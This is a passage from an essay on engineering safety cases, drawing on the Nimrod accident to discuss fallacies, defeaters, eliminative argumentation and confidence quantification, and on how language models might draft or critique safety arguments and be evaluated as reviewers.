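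Two of the fallacies concern omissions. Both versions of the air traffic control argument overlooked interactions between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. The whole system could be unsafe even if every region followed its rules, as with the Nimrod's valve and duct. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* asks authors to record such interactions in the diagram, for example as assumptions about the state of the other system.

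In the nuclear waste case, a panel of experts chose the scenarios. Greenwell and colleagues suggest listing some of the scenarios the experts considered but excluded, with the reasons. A similar list would be useful for AI recommendations. If the pump assistant listed the causes it had rejected and why, the crew could check its reasons for ruling out the misaligned shaft, or see that it hadn't reported considering it.

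The team also compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories, which reviewers can use as a checklist. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments don't contain it, and wishful thinking because authors seldom express it openly. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately withheld information and that everyone had assumed the aircraft was safe. A reviewer who checks only the written reasoning could easily miss both problems.

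### Looking for reasons to doubt

One way to address these problems is to make authors write down how their argument could fail. A defeater is an explicit reason to doubt part of an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which the table applies to the Nimrod.

| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Nimrod example |
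|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | the claim | Fuel from refuelling can run back into the compartment |
| Undermining | the evidence | Maintenance records show far more leaks than the stated rate |
| Undercutting | the step from evidence to claim | Years of safe flying before the refuelling equipment arrived say nothing about its dangers |

QBAFs have no direct way to represent the last kind.

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole argument around doubts, called defeaters. The author states a claim, lists the doubts about it, and tries to remove each one with evidence or further argument. That evidence may raise new doubts, which need answers too. A branch of the argument can end, for example, when the premises of an inference logically guarantee its conclusion. In principle, confidence in the claim should grow as the author eliminates doubts.

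A technician might doubt whether the load test certificate belongs to the bearing that the crew fitted in the restarted pump. Checking the serial number would remove this doubt. The technician might also wonder whether a sound bearing could still fail because of something else in the pump. The certificate can't rule that out, so the crew would have to inspect the shaft or leave the doubt visible.

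An author could also do this as a formality. Someone who lists three easy doubts and removes them all can appear to have a stronger case than someone who lists ten serious doubts and removes nine. A count of removed doubts is therefore meaningless unless readers know roughly how thorough the search was. *CoDefeater* (2024) notes that one standard for safety arguments requires a thorough search for defeaters, but it's hard to know when a search has been thorough enough.

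Who searches for problems in a safety case matters a lot. People who flew the Nimrod could have pointed out that the duct was hot throughout the flight, and people who repaired it could have questioned the leak rate. Kelly argues that a safety case also needs someone skilled at challenging it, and that organisations often overlook this skill. QinetiQ was independent of BAE on paper, but an effective challenger needs enough time to read the evidence, access to the aircraft, and the authority to withhold a signature.

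Some researchers instead propose calculating how confident people should be in a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway) reports little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually work through an example and show that the result is plausible, rather than running a controlled experiment or applying the technique to past cases.

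This objection is stronger here than it is for ArgLLMs, whose designers can compare thousands of verdicts with known answers. Serious accidents are rare, so a technique could give inflated figures for years without anyone finding out. Even a sound formula also needs correct inputs. If an engineer had entered the Nimrod's non-existent fire suppression system as strong evidence, the formula would have made the aircraft look safer.

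### Language models as authors and critics

Language models can now draft safety arguments, and regulators have started to respond. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says companies should be open about where they have used AI, including to draft text, compile arguments or analyse safety. Companies must also make sure the material is suitable for its purpose.

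Disclosure is sensible but won't reveal which statements are wrong. If a model drafted a safety case from documents that wrongly listed a fire suppression system, it would presumably repeat the error in more polished prose. One of Haddon-Cave's main complaints was that safety cases are too long to read, and models could make this worse because adding pages would take the author almost no effort.

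Models may be more useful for finding defeaters. *CoDefeater* examines how well they do this in two case studies, including one on a small uncrewed aircraft. The study of GPT-4 Turbo looks at the same task. Both papers date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The more recent *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers models that review GSN safety cases, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers how to judge model-written defeaters automatically. Automatic judging would be useful because a model can produce objections much faster than engineers can investigate them, and many of the objections may be unfounded, as in the experiments on omitted steps.

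Suppose a model lists 50 defeaters for a safety case, five of which are important, and an engineer needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take more than eight hours. A filter that keeps 80% of the important ones and 20% of the others would leave 13, which the engineer could read in just over two hours. But it would discard one important defeater, which might be the equivalent of H73. A study of such filters should therefore report how many important defeaters they discard, not only how often they agree with human raters.

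A model reviewer also needs access to more than the argument. Given only a GSN chart, it could flag that three premises about training don't support the claim, but it couldn't detect that a compartment has no fire suppression system. With the maintenance records, it could have compared the leak rate with the actual number of leaks. An ordinary search of the hazard log would have found the open hazards, but somebody would still have had to run it and refuse to sign until BAE had dealt with them.

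Investigators have already established what was wrong with old safety cases, so researchers could use them to test model reviewers. But a current model's training data probably includes accounts of the Nimrod, and the model may recall the cause of the fire instead of working it out. Unpublished safety cases with planted flaws would be a better test, as long as the researchers also included sound ones. They could give some engineers the model's defeaters and let others work alone, then compare how many flaws each group found and how many sound arguments it rejected.
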